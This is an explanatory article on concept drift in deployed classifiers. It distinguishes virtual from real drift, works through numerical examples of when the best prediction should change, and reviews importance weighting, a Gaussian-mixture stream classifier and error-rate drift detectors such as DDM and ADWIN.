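# Virtual drift and real concept change: when a deployed classifier should change its predictions

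## What drift is and when a prediction should change

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email. A learning algorithm builds it from labelled examples, and an organisation then deploys it on new, unlabelled inputs. This works as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones and relate to the labels in the same way. But the data often stops following the distribution of the training set, for example because customers change their habits, a factory replaces a sensor or a legislature rewrites the tax code. Researchers who study data streams call this concept drift, while those who work with one training set and one test set usually call it dataset shift.

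An operator who suspects drift needs to find out whether the data changed, whether the correct prediction for a given input changed, and whether to alter the learned model. These questions have different answers more often than the field's terminology suggests. Either the inputs or the probabilities of the labels can change a lot while every correct prediction stays the same.

### Definitions

X is the input, a list of measured features, and Y is its label. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of input occurs. P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. This probability can be between 0 and 1. For example, one loan applicant may default while another with an identical file repays, so the file determines only a probability of default. Multiplying P(X) by P(Y|X) gives the joint distribution P(X,Y). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues,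 2015) defines a "concept" as this joint distribution. Under this definition, concept drift is any change in P(X,Y), which must come from a change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both.

Virtual drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same label probabilities, so the shift is also called "label-preserving". Real drift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for a flat. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her, but articles on holiday homes are not. Virtual drift occurs if the site hires a new editor with a different writing style, because the articles look different but the same topics remain relevant. Real drift occurs if she buys a home and starts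 planning a holiday, because the relevance of the two topics reverses even though the articles have not changed.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall share of each label, while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each label, stays the same. It sounds like a third kind of drift. In most cases it is real drift, because Bayes' rule makes P(Y|X) depend on P(Y). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the exact relation for two labels. It is easiest to read in odds, the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0. If the share of label 1 in the population goes from b to b′, then at every input

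new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose label shift reduces label 1 from half of the population to a fifth. The odds of label 1 at every input drop to a quarter of what they were, so an input that had a 0.70 probability of label 1 now has 0.37. The probability stays the same only at inputs whose label is certain. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) classifies label shift as virtual drift, but this is correct only where the classes do not overlap.

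The true boundary is the surface in input space where the best possible prediction switches from one label to another. The learned boundary is the surface where the deployed classifier's own prediction switches. Training is meant to bring the two together, but with limited data and an imperfect model, some gap usually remains. This gap can't be measured directly in real streams because, as Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) point out in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, the true boundary is not directly observable there. The gap is also why virtual drift can still hurt a learned model, for instance when inputs start to arrive from a region that the training data never covered. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this "expansionary" virtual drift.

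Many classifiers, especially neural networks, first compute a representation of the input, which is a vector of internal features, and predict from that. The margin is the distance of an input, or of its representation, from the learned boundary. Representation movement is a change over time in where inputs fall in the model's feature space, measured without labels. If the model's weights are fixed, a given input always has the same representation, so any representation movement comes from a change in P(X). A change in P(Y|X) alone does not move the representations, so detecting it requires labels.

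### Where the terms came from and where they conflict

Žliobaitė credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. Their program, STAGGER, learned logical descriptions of a category from a sequence of labelled examples. They had in mind cases such as a fox that must revise its idea of prey because the rabbit's coat is brown only in summer, or a volcanic eruption after which the old signs of rain no longer work. They were concerned with telling drift from noise, since one failed prediction is not enough to show whether the case was an exception or the concept has begun to change. They did not yet divide drift into real and virtual.

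In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat distinguished real drift, a change in the world such as a change of fashion, from virtual drift, which "does not occur in reality but, rather, in the computer model". They said virtual drift arises mainly because the training examples arrive in a skewed order, with some types of instance bunched together, or because the features omit something relevant.

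Under the current definitions, those two causes produce different kinds of drift. A skewed order changes only P(X), so the drift is still virtual, but a missing feature can make the drift real. Widmer and Kubat imagine a robot that moves through a foreign world and learns rules for survival there, and they note that growing a palm tree takes different techniques in Africa and on the Arctic Circle. If the robot has no sensor for latitude, the same measured features go with success in one place and failure in the other, so P(Y|X) changes when the robot moves. The fox also faces real drift if the season is not among its features, because the probability that a white shape is prey goes up in December. If the season is included, the meaning of a white coat stays the same. Whether a drift counts as real therefore depends partly on what the designers chose to measure, which the formal definitions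 tend to obscure.

Later authors defined the distinction in terms of probability distributions rather than the world and the model, but their definitions differed. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, reports a usage in which virtual drift is any change in P(X|Y), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes. She declines to use the distinction because one quantity depends on the other through Bayes' rule. A 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues, including Žliobaitė, first defines virtual drift narrowly, as a change in P(X) that doesn't affect P(Y|X). It then lists rival meanings from earlier papers, including one in which virtual drift moves the decision boundary, and finally adopts a broad definition, any change in P(X). About a year later, Webb and colleagues judged the terminology "non-uniform and inconsistently applied". They proposed "class drift" for any change in P(Y|X), and "pure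 class drift" for the case where P(X) stays fixed.

Recent papers still define virtual drift differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in P(X) as virtual drift, whatever happens to the labels, so a drift can be both virtual and real. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) and the benchmark by Iovine and colleagues call drift virtual only if P(Y|X) stays the same. Under the broader definition, knowing that a drift was virtual doesn't tell an engineer whether the labels changed. Only the narrower definition makes the term informative about predictions, so it is the one to keep.

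Even under the narrow definition, real and virtual drift are hard to tell apart. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* gives credit card fraud as an example of both occurring at once. It classes shoppers' changed spending in the holiday season as real drift and fraudsters' changed tactics as virtual. One could as easily argue the reverse, but more plausibly each change affects both the mix of transactions and the probability that a given transaction is fraudulent. Holiday shopping alters the mix and also makes a large purchase at an unfamiliar shop less suspicious than it was in October. New tactics add fraudulent transactions of a type that was rarely fraudulent before, which raises the probability of fraud for that type.

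### When the best prediction changes

Take two labels, 0 and 1, and write p(x) for P(Y=1|x). Suppose that correct predictions cost nothing, that a false positive (predicting 1 when the label is 0) costs F, and that a false negative costs M. Predicting 1 at x then has an expected cost of (1 − p(x))F, and predicting 0 has an expected cost of p(x)M. Predicting 1 is the better choice when p(x) exceeds the threshold

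t = F / (F + M).

With equal costs, t is 1/2. Elkan gives the general version, in which correct predictions can also have costs or benefits, and an example in which the threshold varies from case to case. A bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because the refusal annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%.

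If costs stay fixed, the best prediction at x changes between two dates only if p(x) crosses t. With more than two labels, it changes only if a different label comes to have the lowest expected cost. This condition does not depend on P(X), so virtual drift cannot change the best prediction for any input. Only real drift can, and even a large change in p(x) has no effect on the best prediction if p(x) stays on the same side of t.

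An example from Webb and colleagues shows that real drift need not change the best prediction, although they use it to make a different point. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, and each has a 10% chance of a defect. The factory improves one of them, and its defect rate falls to 5%. P(Y|X) has changed, so the drift is real. If a missed defect and a false alarm cost the same, the best prediction is "no defect" for both products before and after the improvement. If a missed defect costs enough more to lower the threshold for predicting "defect" to 7%, the improvement changes the best prediction from "defect" to "no defect", but only for the improved product.

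The best predictions can also change while the data stays the same, because t moves if the loss assigned to an error changes. Lesort and colleagues call a change in the learning objective without a change in the data "criterion drift", and note that it affects a learner just as real drift does, because the expected behaviour changes. A detector that monitors only the data will miss criterion drift.

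The survey by Gama and colleagues states the condition correctly: "only the changes that affect the prediction decision require adaptation". Later papers tend to omit this qualification. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, cite the survey for the view that real drift requires adaptation because it makes the current boundary obsolete. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) recommends retraining whenever P(Y|X) changes and allows that virtual drift may need no handling. This works as a rule of thumb but is too strong as a statement about predictions, and a one-dimensional example shows where it fails.

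### A worked example

Let each input be a single number x, drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

P(Y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

This curve climbs from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right and passes 1/2 at x = 0. With equal error costs, the best rule predicts 1 when x > 0. Suppose the deployed classifier has learned this rule, so the true and learned boundaries are both at x = 0 and an input's margin is its distance from zero. The rule is still wrong on about 22% of inputs because the two labels are nearly equally likely near the boundary.

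(a) The inputs move to N(1.5,1) and the curve stays the same. This is a large virtual drift, since the classifier now predicts 1 for 93% of its inputs, up from half. The best prediction for each input doesn't change. The error rate falls to about 11% because fewer inputs are near zero.

(b) The inputs return to N(0,1), and the curve's slope falls from 2 to 0.4. The probability of label 1 drops from 0.88 to 0.60 at x = 1 and changes at every other input except x = 0, so this is real drift nearly everywhere. At a threshold of 1/2, however, no prediction should change, because the flatter curve still crosses 1/2 at x = 0. The error rate rises to about 42% because the feature has become less informative. Retraining on this feature can't lower it, since the current rule is already the best one available.

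The answer is different for an organisation with the same data and drift but a threshold of 0.7, for which a false positive is 7/3 as bad as a false negative. Its best cut-off moves from x = 0.42 to x = 2.12, so its prediction should change from 1 to 0 for every input between the two, including x = 1. These make up about 32% of all inputs.

(c) The slope returns to 2 and the curve shifts right, moving the true boundary to 0.5. P(Y|X) has again changed at every input, but this time predictions at a threshold of 1/2 should change for inputs between 0 and 0.5. These make up 19% of inputs under N(0,1), or 9% if the inputs have also moved to N(1.5,1). Keeping the old rule lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

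P(X) determines how many inputs are affected when predictions flip, and hence how much an update is worth, but not which predictions should flip. Webb and colleagues raise a related difficulty with an older measure of drift, the probability that the old and new rules disagree. If the input distribution has also changed, it is unclear which distribution to use when computing that probability. For an operator deciding about tomorrow's traffic, the current distribution is the natural choice.

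### Possible responses

An update is any change to the deployed system's behaviour, whether through new weights, a new threshold, reweighted training data or a changed prediction for a given input. Operators can respond to drift in roughly six ways, some of which involve no update.

- Keep the model. This is the right response in (a), and, if only the predicted labels matter, in (b) at a threshold of 1/2. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses it as a baseline, with a model that learns from loans issued before 2010 and then stays as it is.
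- Recalibrate. The operator leaves the model alone and fits a correction from its scores to the label frequencies now observed. The same paper does this with isotonic regression, which corrects the probabilities while preserving the order in which the model ranks its inputs.
- Reweight. The operator gives more weight to training examples that resemble current inputs and fits the model again. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, notes that under virtual drift this matters for continued training and not for the predictor already in service, which is still correct input by input.
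- Retrain. The operator fits new weights to recent labelled data. This is the most thorough response and usually the dearest.
- Abstain. The system withholds its prediction on some inputs and passes them to a person, which suits regions where the training data was thin or where p(x) is close to the threshold.
- Collect labels. This changes no prediction by itself. It buys evidence about P(Y|X), which the inputs alone cannot supply.

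Retraining is the most studied response to drift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes the conventional strategy as retraining whenever a detector finds a substantial shift, and examines whether a new model is worth its cost compared with keeping the old one. *When to Retrain* (2026) accounts for the delay between the decision to retrain and the new model's deployment, during which the stale model keeps making predictions.

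In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), retraining is justified when the probability of a shift exceeds the loss from needless retraining divided by the loss from keeping an outdated model. If the first loss is a fifth of the second, a 20% probability of a shift is enough. This rule is exact if retraining incurs the same loss whether or not a shift has happened and, when one has, removes all of the loss from the outdated model. In case (b), at a threshold of 1/2, the shift is certain, but the outdated model's predictions incur no extra loss. The second loss is therefore zero, and no probability of a shift justifies retraining for the sake of the predictions.

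Either the model or its prediction for a given input can change without the other. In (b), a system that reports probabilities should be recalibrated, because it still gives 0.88 at x = 1, where the true probability is 0.60. Recalibration changes every reported probability except the one at x = 0, but it changes no predicted labels at a threshold of 1/2. In (c), the operator can correct the labels without changing the model's weights. The shift in the curve lowers the log-odds by 1 at every input, so the operator can raise the threshold on the old model's score from 0.50 to 0.73. This changes the labels only for inputs between 0 and 0.5.

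A new threshold is enough here because the new probabilities rank the inputs in the same order as the old ones. With many features, the boundary can also rotate, so that some predictions should change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, and inputs with the same old score can need different predictions. No threshold or recalibration of that score can separate those inputs, so the model itself has to change. Unlike a new threshold, however, retraining estimates the whole boundary again from a finite sample, so it can flip predictions in places where p(x) never crossed the threshold. In case (c), for example, the retrained boundary might land at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the predictions for the inputs in between would go from correct to wrong.

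## Whether an input shift alone harms a classifier

Virtual drift does not change the best prediction for any input, and some researchers conclude that an operator can ignore it. *When Does Oversampling Help?*, a recent comparison of methods for streams in which one label is rare, argues that changes in P(X) alone "do not affect the decision boundary of the model", so handling them "may not be required". The paper is firmer when explaining its choice of test data. It states that drift in P(X) or P(Y) alone "does not require model adaptation", and its synthetic streams therefore contain only real drift. Including P(Y) is a mistake if drift in P(Y) means label shift, which is usually real drift.

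Virtual drift changes P(X) but not the true boundary. It can still harm a classifier whose learned boundary differs from the true one. Whether it does depends on how far apart the two boundaries are where the new inputs fall.

According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, researchers who work on data streams have often dismissed the distinction between real and virtual drift as having little practical relevance, on the grounds that both require an update. Case (a) of the worked example is a counterexample, because the old rule remained the best one.

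### How the error rate changes when only the inputs move

Let Z(x) be the classifier's expected loss at input x. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, Z(x) is just the probability of an error there. Write Z₀ for this quantity under the old P(Y|X) and Z₁ under the new one, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss into two parts:

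E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The first part is the effect of the change in inputs, and the second is the effect of the change in P(Y|X). Under virtual drift, Z₁ equals Z₀, so the second part is zero. The first part can be positive or negative, and in case (a) it was about −11 percentage points.

When the first part is positive, there are two possible reasons. The inputs may have moved to a region where the labels are hard to predict, in which case no update on the same features helps. Or they may have moved to a region where the learned boundary differs from the true one, in which case an update can help a great deal.

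An example shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose a classifier predicts from soil moisture whether a crop will thrive. Let x be moisture on a scale where the crop thrives with probability 0.9 between 0 and 2, and with probability 0.1 in drier or wetter soil. The training fields come from a dry district where x follows N(0,1), so only 2.3% of them are too wet. The classifier can use only one cut-off, and its best rule is to predict "thrives" when x > 0. This rule is wrong on 11.8% of fields, not much more than the unavoidable 10%.

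The operator then starts using the classifier in a wet district, where x follows N(2,1). The crop responds to moisture exactly as before, so the drift is purely virtual. But half of the fields are now too wet, and the classifier predicts that the crop will thrive on all of them, so the error rate rises to 50%.

### Sparse regions and new regions

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* distinguishes two ways virtual drift exposes a poor boundary. In "zoom-in" drift, the inputs concentrate in a region where earlier data was sparse, so the model had learned only a rough approximation of the boundary. This did little damage while such inputs were rare. In "expansionary" drift, some or all of the inputs come from an entirely new region. The guide calls this drift "pure" if all of them do. Otherwise, real drift may also occur in the familiar region.

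The move to the wet district is a zoom-in drift, and it also shows that having too few examples is only one reason for a poor boundary. With 100 training fields, only two or three would be too wet, and even a classifier with two cut-offs might miss the upper one. With 10,000 fields, about 230 would be too wet, and the same classifier would easily find the upper cut-off. A classifier with one cut-off gets the wet fields wrong however many examples it has. More data from the wet region fixes the two-cut-off classifier's error. Fixing the one-cut-off classifier's error requires either a more flexible model or a different choice of where the classifier should be accurate.

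According to the guide, the existing model is "unlikely to perform well" under expansionary drift. This is a reasonable expectation, but it doesn't always hold. If the inputs in case (a) had moved to N(6,1), almost all of them would have been outside the range of the training data, but the old rule would still have classified them correctly because the relation between x and the label happens to continue in the same direction. In the crop example, the relation reverses. The old data can't show which will happen, so an operator needs labels from the new region or good outside knowledge of it.

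The definition of virtual drift is also hard to apply to expansion. If the old distribution produced no inputs in a region, there is no data on the old P(Y|X) there, so nobody can check that it stayed the same. The guide handles this by calling a drift virtual when all past inputs keep their classification, even if the new region brings new labels. That makes the definition usable, but an operator can't infer anything about the labels in the new region from knowing that an expansion is "virtual".

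Updating a classifier for virtual drift as if it were real drift can make it lose knowledge that is still valid, a problem that researchers in continual learning call catastrophic forgetting. In one of their standard tests, a neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Each new pair expands the range of inputs but changes nothing about the earlier digits. Yet if the network continues training on only the newest pair, its accuracy on the earlier ones falls almost to zero, according to the guide.

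### Separating the two drifts in an experiment

To compare the harm from real and virtual drift, an experimenter has to produce each without the other, but recorded streams usually contain both in unknown amounts. Simple methods are to flip the labels in one region, which gives only real drift, or to drop the inputs from one region, which gives only virtual drift. Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) object in *Real vs. Virtual Drift* that neither resembles the changes that occur in practice, and propose a method that takes both kinds of drift from real data.

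The method first uses a drift detector to cut a recorded stream into batches, then shuffles each batch to remove any drift left inside it. Next, it fits a model of P(Y|X,T), where T is the batch that an example came from. The model estimates how likely each label was for a given input in a given period, so it can label inputs from one period according to the relation between inputs and labels that held in another. In a weather stream, for example, it could draw labels for measurements from an early decade using the relation from a later one.

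With n batches, this produces n² combinations of inputs and relations. Combinations with the same inputs differ only by real drift, and those with the same relation differ only by virtual drift. The labels are drawn at random from the model's probabilities, which preserves the uncertainty in the original data. Hinder and colleagues recommend cross-validation to check that the model predicts well, and statistical tests to check that the batches differ.

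Their experiment used five synthetic streams (Agrawal, Mixed, RandomTree, SEA and Sine) and five recorded ones (Credit Card, Electricity, Http, Forest Cover Type and Nebraska Weather). The synthetic streams come with real drift only, so the researchers created virtual drift by sampling some regions more than others. The recorded streams kept their natural virtual drift. For real drift, the researchers used the natural change that a random forest had learned, and in some cases strengthened it by flipping labels. In Credit Card and Http the natural change was too weak, so they used flipped labels alone.

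The researchers tested five types of model. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) have flat decision boundaries. The other three can have curved or broken ones: a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training examples. In each run, the researchers trained a model on 400 examples and tested it on three sets of 200, one without drift, one with real drift and one with virtual drift. They did 500 runs per stream.

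They scored predictions by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between predicted and actual labels. For two labels, with TP and TN the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions and FP and FN the numbers of false ones,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, even when one label is rare. The main result is how often the score was lower under drift than without it.

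Both virtual and real drift lowered the scores of all five models, on synthetic and recorded streams. On the synthetic streams the effect was strong, and stronger for real drift, as textbooks would predict. On the recorded streams the effect was much weaker, and virtual drift tended to do slightly more harm than real drift for every model except the linear SVM, even though the researchers had amplified some of the real drift and none of the virtual drift. In the three recorded streams without flipped labels, virtual drift was clearly more harmful to all five models. Hinder and colleagues attribute the difference between synthetic and recorded streams to the simple decision rules in the synthetic ones, on which the models also scored much higher overall.

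The result is good evidence against ignoring virtual drift, but weaker evidence that virtual drift is worse than real concept change. The experiment counts how often performance fell, not how far, so frequent small losses count for more than occasional large ones. The researchers also didn't match the two drifts in size. They compared the changes that occurred in these streams, and a stream with milder input shifts or more abrupt changes of relation could give the opposite ranking. The random forest also has to extrapolate when it labels inputs that were rare in the period whose relation it imitates. Its labels are therefore least reliable in the sparse regions where virtual drift should do the most damage.

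MCC also depends on the mix of inputs, so virtual drift can lower it even when the learned boundary has no fault. In case (a), the deployed rule remains the best possible one and its error rate halves, but its MCC falls from 0.56 to 0.44 because label 0 has become rare and its remaining examples lie mostly near the boundary. Hinder and colleagues saw similar results with balanced accuracy and F1 scores, but these depend on the mix too. Some of the harm they attribute to virtual drift may therefore be a change in the difficulty of the task, which no update would remove.

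An earlier experiment, *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022), used plain accuracy, which is easier to interpret. It reports that either kind of drift significantly reduced accuracy on nearly all its combinations of models and datasets, and that the loss was greater when real drift was added to virtual drift. It created the drifts by switching labels and by dividing the input space with a random decision tree, which are the kind of artificial changes the 2026 method was meant to replace.

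### When old data still helps

Hinder and colleagues also tested the effect of including examples from the wrong side of a drift in the training set. This is common because a detector seldom finds the exact moment of change, so some outdated data stays in the training window. They compared a model trained on 400 examples from the test distribution with one trained on the same 400 plus 200 from a drifted distribution.

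On the synthetic streams, adding examples with real drift usually did harm. For all but one of the model types, more than half of the streams had over an 85% chance of a lower score. Adding examples with virtual drift was mostly harmless or useful, depending on the model. The median chance of a lower score was below 50% for the neural network, the random forest and nearest neighbours, and above 50% for logistic regression and the linear SVM. A flexible model can fit the extra region without losing accuracy elsewhere, but a linear model that shifts its flat boundary to fit the new examples may get worse on the old ones.

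On the three recorded streams without flipped labels, the drifted examples improved the score more often than they lowered it, even when the drift was real. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator is estimating a defect rate that is now 10%. With 400 current examples, the typical error is 1.5 percentage points. Adding 200 old examples from a time when the rate was 11% biases the estimate upward by a third of a point, but the larger sample reduces the random error, and the typical total error falls to 1.3 points. If the old rate was 20%, the bias is more than 3 points, and the estimate is better without the old data.

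The usual practice of discarding all data from before a real drift therefore makes sense after large changes but can waste useful data after small ones. The more current data there is, the smaller the change must be for the old data to help. With 40,000 current examples instead of 400, the random error would already be tiny, and adding even the 11% data in the same proportion would do more harm than good.

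### Importance weighting

If an operator knows that P(Y|X) has not changed, the old labels are all still valid. The old examples just have the wrong mix of inputs, and importance weighting corrects this. Each example receives the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the density of inputs at x in the new data divided by their density in the old. For any classifier f, the average loss on the new data then equals the weighted average on the old:

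E_new[loss(f(X), Y)] = E_old[w(X) × loss(f(X), Y)].

The equation holds because multiplying the old density by w gives the new one, while P(Y|X) is the same on both sides. In practice, the operator estimates w from old and new inputs, without new labels, and trains the model to minimise (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n old examples.

In the crop example, w(x) is exp(2x − 2). A training field at x = 3 counts about 55 times as much as one at x = 1, and a field at x = 0 counts about a seventh as much as one at x = 1. With these weights, the best rule with one cut-off predicts "thrives" when x < 2. Its error rate in the wet district is 11.8% instead of 50%.

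This update corrects the prediction for every field that is too wet (above 2) and makes it wrong for every field that is too dry (below 0), although the best prediction didn't change for any of them. A classifier with one cut-off cannot be accurate at both ends, so the weights determine which end it gets right. If the operator still serves the dry district, the old rule should stay in use there.

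Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on whether the model can represent the true relation. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved this for parametric models, which have a fixed number of adjustable quantities. If no setting of the model matches the true relation, the density ratio gives the best weights as the sample grows; if some setting does, equal weights are best. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, illustrate the first case by fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve. The best-fitting line depends on which stretch of the curve the data comes from. Given enough data, a quadratic model would recover the same curve from any stretch.

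*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) reports a simulation in which the inputs shifted from N(0.8, 0.5²) in training to N(0, 0.35²) in testing. A degree-3 polynomial, which could represent the true relation, did as well without importance weights as with them. Weighting did improve a degree-2 polynomial, which could not represent the relation.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the second half of Shimodaira's result. They proved that if the model can represent the true relation, no method improves on ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor, under conditions that logistic regression meets. The remaining loss is of the order of

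Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S measures how precisely the old inputs determine the model's parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in those parameters matter for the new inputs. The formula also shows why zoom-in drift can harm even a correct model. If the old data contains little information about the parameters that matter most in the new region, the trace is large and the loss stays high until n is very large. Weighting doesn't help, because it can't add information that the old data lacks.

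Flexibility alone does not make weighting unnecessary. Gogolashvili and colleagues show this for kernel ridge regression, which can be as flexible as the user likes. If the true relation has a feature that the model class excludes, such as a sudden jump where the model allows only smooth curves, the unweighted method converges to the best fit for the old inputs instead of the new ones. Large neural networks can represent a great many relations, and Gogolashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a network early in training but hardly at all once it had separated the classes.

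Weighting can also make the result less precise, because when a few examples have very large weights, the result depends mostly on them. A standard approximation for the effective number of examples is n, the number of training examples, divided by the average squared weight under the old inputs. In the crop example, the effective number for 10,000 training fields is about 180. If the inputs had moved to N(3,1) instead of N(2,1), it would be about one.

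*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another remedy from Shimodaira, which raises the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 1/2, the 10,000 fields have an effective sample size of about 3,700. But the weighted fields then resemble a district halfway between the dry and wet ones, where the old and new rules are equally good, so the gain in stability comes from correcting only half of the shift. Another remedy is to cap the weights, and Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen cap can speed up convergence.

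Some of the variation in the weights may be unrelated to the label. If new photographs are brighter than old ones but brightness is irrelevant to the task, weighting will favour the bright old photographs and effectively discard many useful dark ones. To address this, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first learn a representation from the old labelled data, then estimate the density ratio between old and new representations, and then train a weighted classifier on these representations. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

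It relies on the representation keeping all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. If the representation omits some of it, P(Y|representation) can differ between old and new data even though P(Y|X) is the same, much as the missing latitude sensor made the robot's drift real. Weights computed from the representation cannot correct this difference.

No version of importance weighting can handle a pure expansion. Where the old data has no inputs, the ratio has a zero denominator and there are no examples to weight. Oda therefore gives both reweighting and data collection as the responses to virtual drift.

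### Adding to the model and keeping the rest

An operator who has labels from a new region can extend the model there and leave the rest unchanged. *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) describes a classifier, OGMMF-VRD, that works this way. It represents each class as a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters in input space, and gives a new input the label of the cluster most likely to have produced it. Each cluster covers its own area, so adding one usually has little effect on predictions far away.

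The system learns its first clusters from an initial batch of labelled examples and records the lowest density any of them has under the nearest cluster of its own class. This value, θ, marks the edge of the familiar region. When another labelled example arrives, the system shifts and reshapes the nearest cluster of the same class slightly towards it. If the example's density is below θ, the system also creates a new cluster centred on the example and then lowers θ to that density, so only an example with a still lower density will create another cluster.

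A single mislabelled example could create a cluster in the middle of another class. To prevent this, a filter skips any example whose nearest neighbours nearly all have a different label. For severe real drift, the system uses a drift detector called EDDM, which monitors the classifier's errors. When EDDM detects drift, the system discards its clusters and learns new ones from recent data. While that data accumulates, the system can use whichever of up to 20 saved earlier models best fits the first new examples.

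Oliveira and colleagues tested the system on seven synthetic and seven real datasets. It was significantly more accurate than three earlier methods with separate mechanisms for real and virtual drift. Among general-purpose ensembles, which combine many classifiers, it was significantly more accurate than two versions of Oza bagging, but not than Adaptive Random Forest, Leveraging Bagging or the Accuracy Weighted Ensemble. Adaptive Random Forest had a better average rank for accuracy, 2.48 against 3.42, where 1 is best. The system needs the true label of every example soon after predicting it. Oliveira and colleagues list delayed labels and rare classes among the unsolved problems.

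They also removed each mechanism in turn to measure its effect on the synthetic data. The mechanism for new regions and mild real drift gave small but significant accuracy gains on four of the seven datasets, and helped most on those with virtual drift. The reset improved accuracy on all seven. It helped most on Virtual 9, where inputs keep appearing in new regions and no real drift occurs.

The system's design implies that a reset on Virtual 9 discards valid knowledge. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the reset helped because the detector reacted quickly and the new arrangement was easy to learn from scratch, making it faster to start again than to adjust the old clusters one example at a time. The detector monitors only errors, and virtual drift on this dataset caused enough of them to trigger a reset, which was designed for severe real drift.

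## Error-rate alarms as evidence of concept change

EDDM, the detector behind those resets, monitors only whether a classifier's predictions are right or wrong. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* calls detectors of this type the most widely studied and applied. Engineers usually take an alarm from these detectors as a sign of real drift, but the error rate can rise for other reasons, and real drift can leave it unchanged.

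### From wrong predictions to an alarm

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the best-known of these detectors, DDM. The classifier predicts a label for each input and then receives the true one. After i examples, DDM computes the share of wrong predictions, pᵢ, and its standard deviation,

sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i].

The Drift Detection Method tracks a classifier's error rate, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, sᵢ, and stores their values from the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The method then replaces the model with one trained only on the examples that arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the drift level, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the model.

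Suppose a classifier has misclassified 10% of its first 1,000 examples, its lowest error rate so far. The drift level is then about 12.8%. If the error rate on new examples doubles to 20% and the errors are evenly spaced, DDM issues a warning after about 106 examples and declares drift after about 239. If the classifier had already handled 10,000 examples, DDM would need about 640 to declare drift, because pᵢ is the average error rate since the last reset.

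*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, which uses only a window of recent results and adjusts the window's length. ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, it drops the older part and raises an alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on its rates of false positives and false negatives in detecting a change in average error, but these bounds do not cover the cause of the change.

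Gama and colleagues use learning theory to justify treating a rise in errors as drift. While the distribution of examples, P(X,Y), stays the same, a learner's error rate should fall as it trains on more examples, so a significant rise suggests that the distribution has changed and the model no longer fits. But this argument supports only the conclusion that P(X,Y) changed, not that P(Y|X) did. Oda objects that error-rate detectors treat every alarm as real drift, although they also raise alarms when only the inputs have changed.

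The original experiments could not have exposed this problem because no test changed the inputs alone. The labelling rule changed in all eight artificial streams. DDM raised no alarm on a set of census records from a single date, where the researchers expected no drift of any kind.

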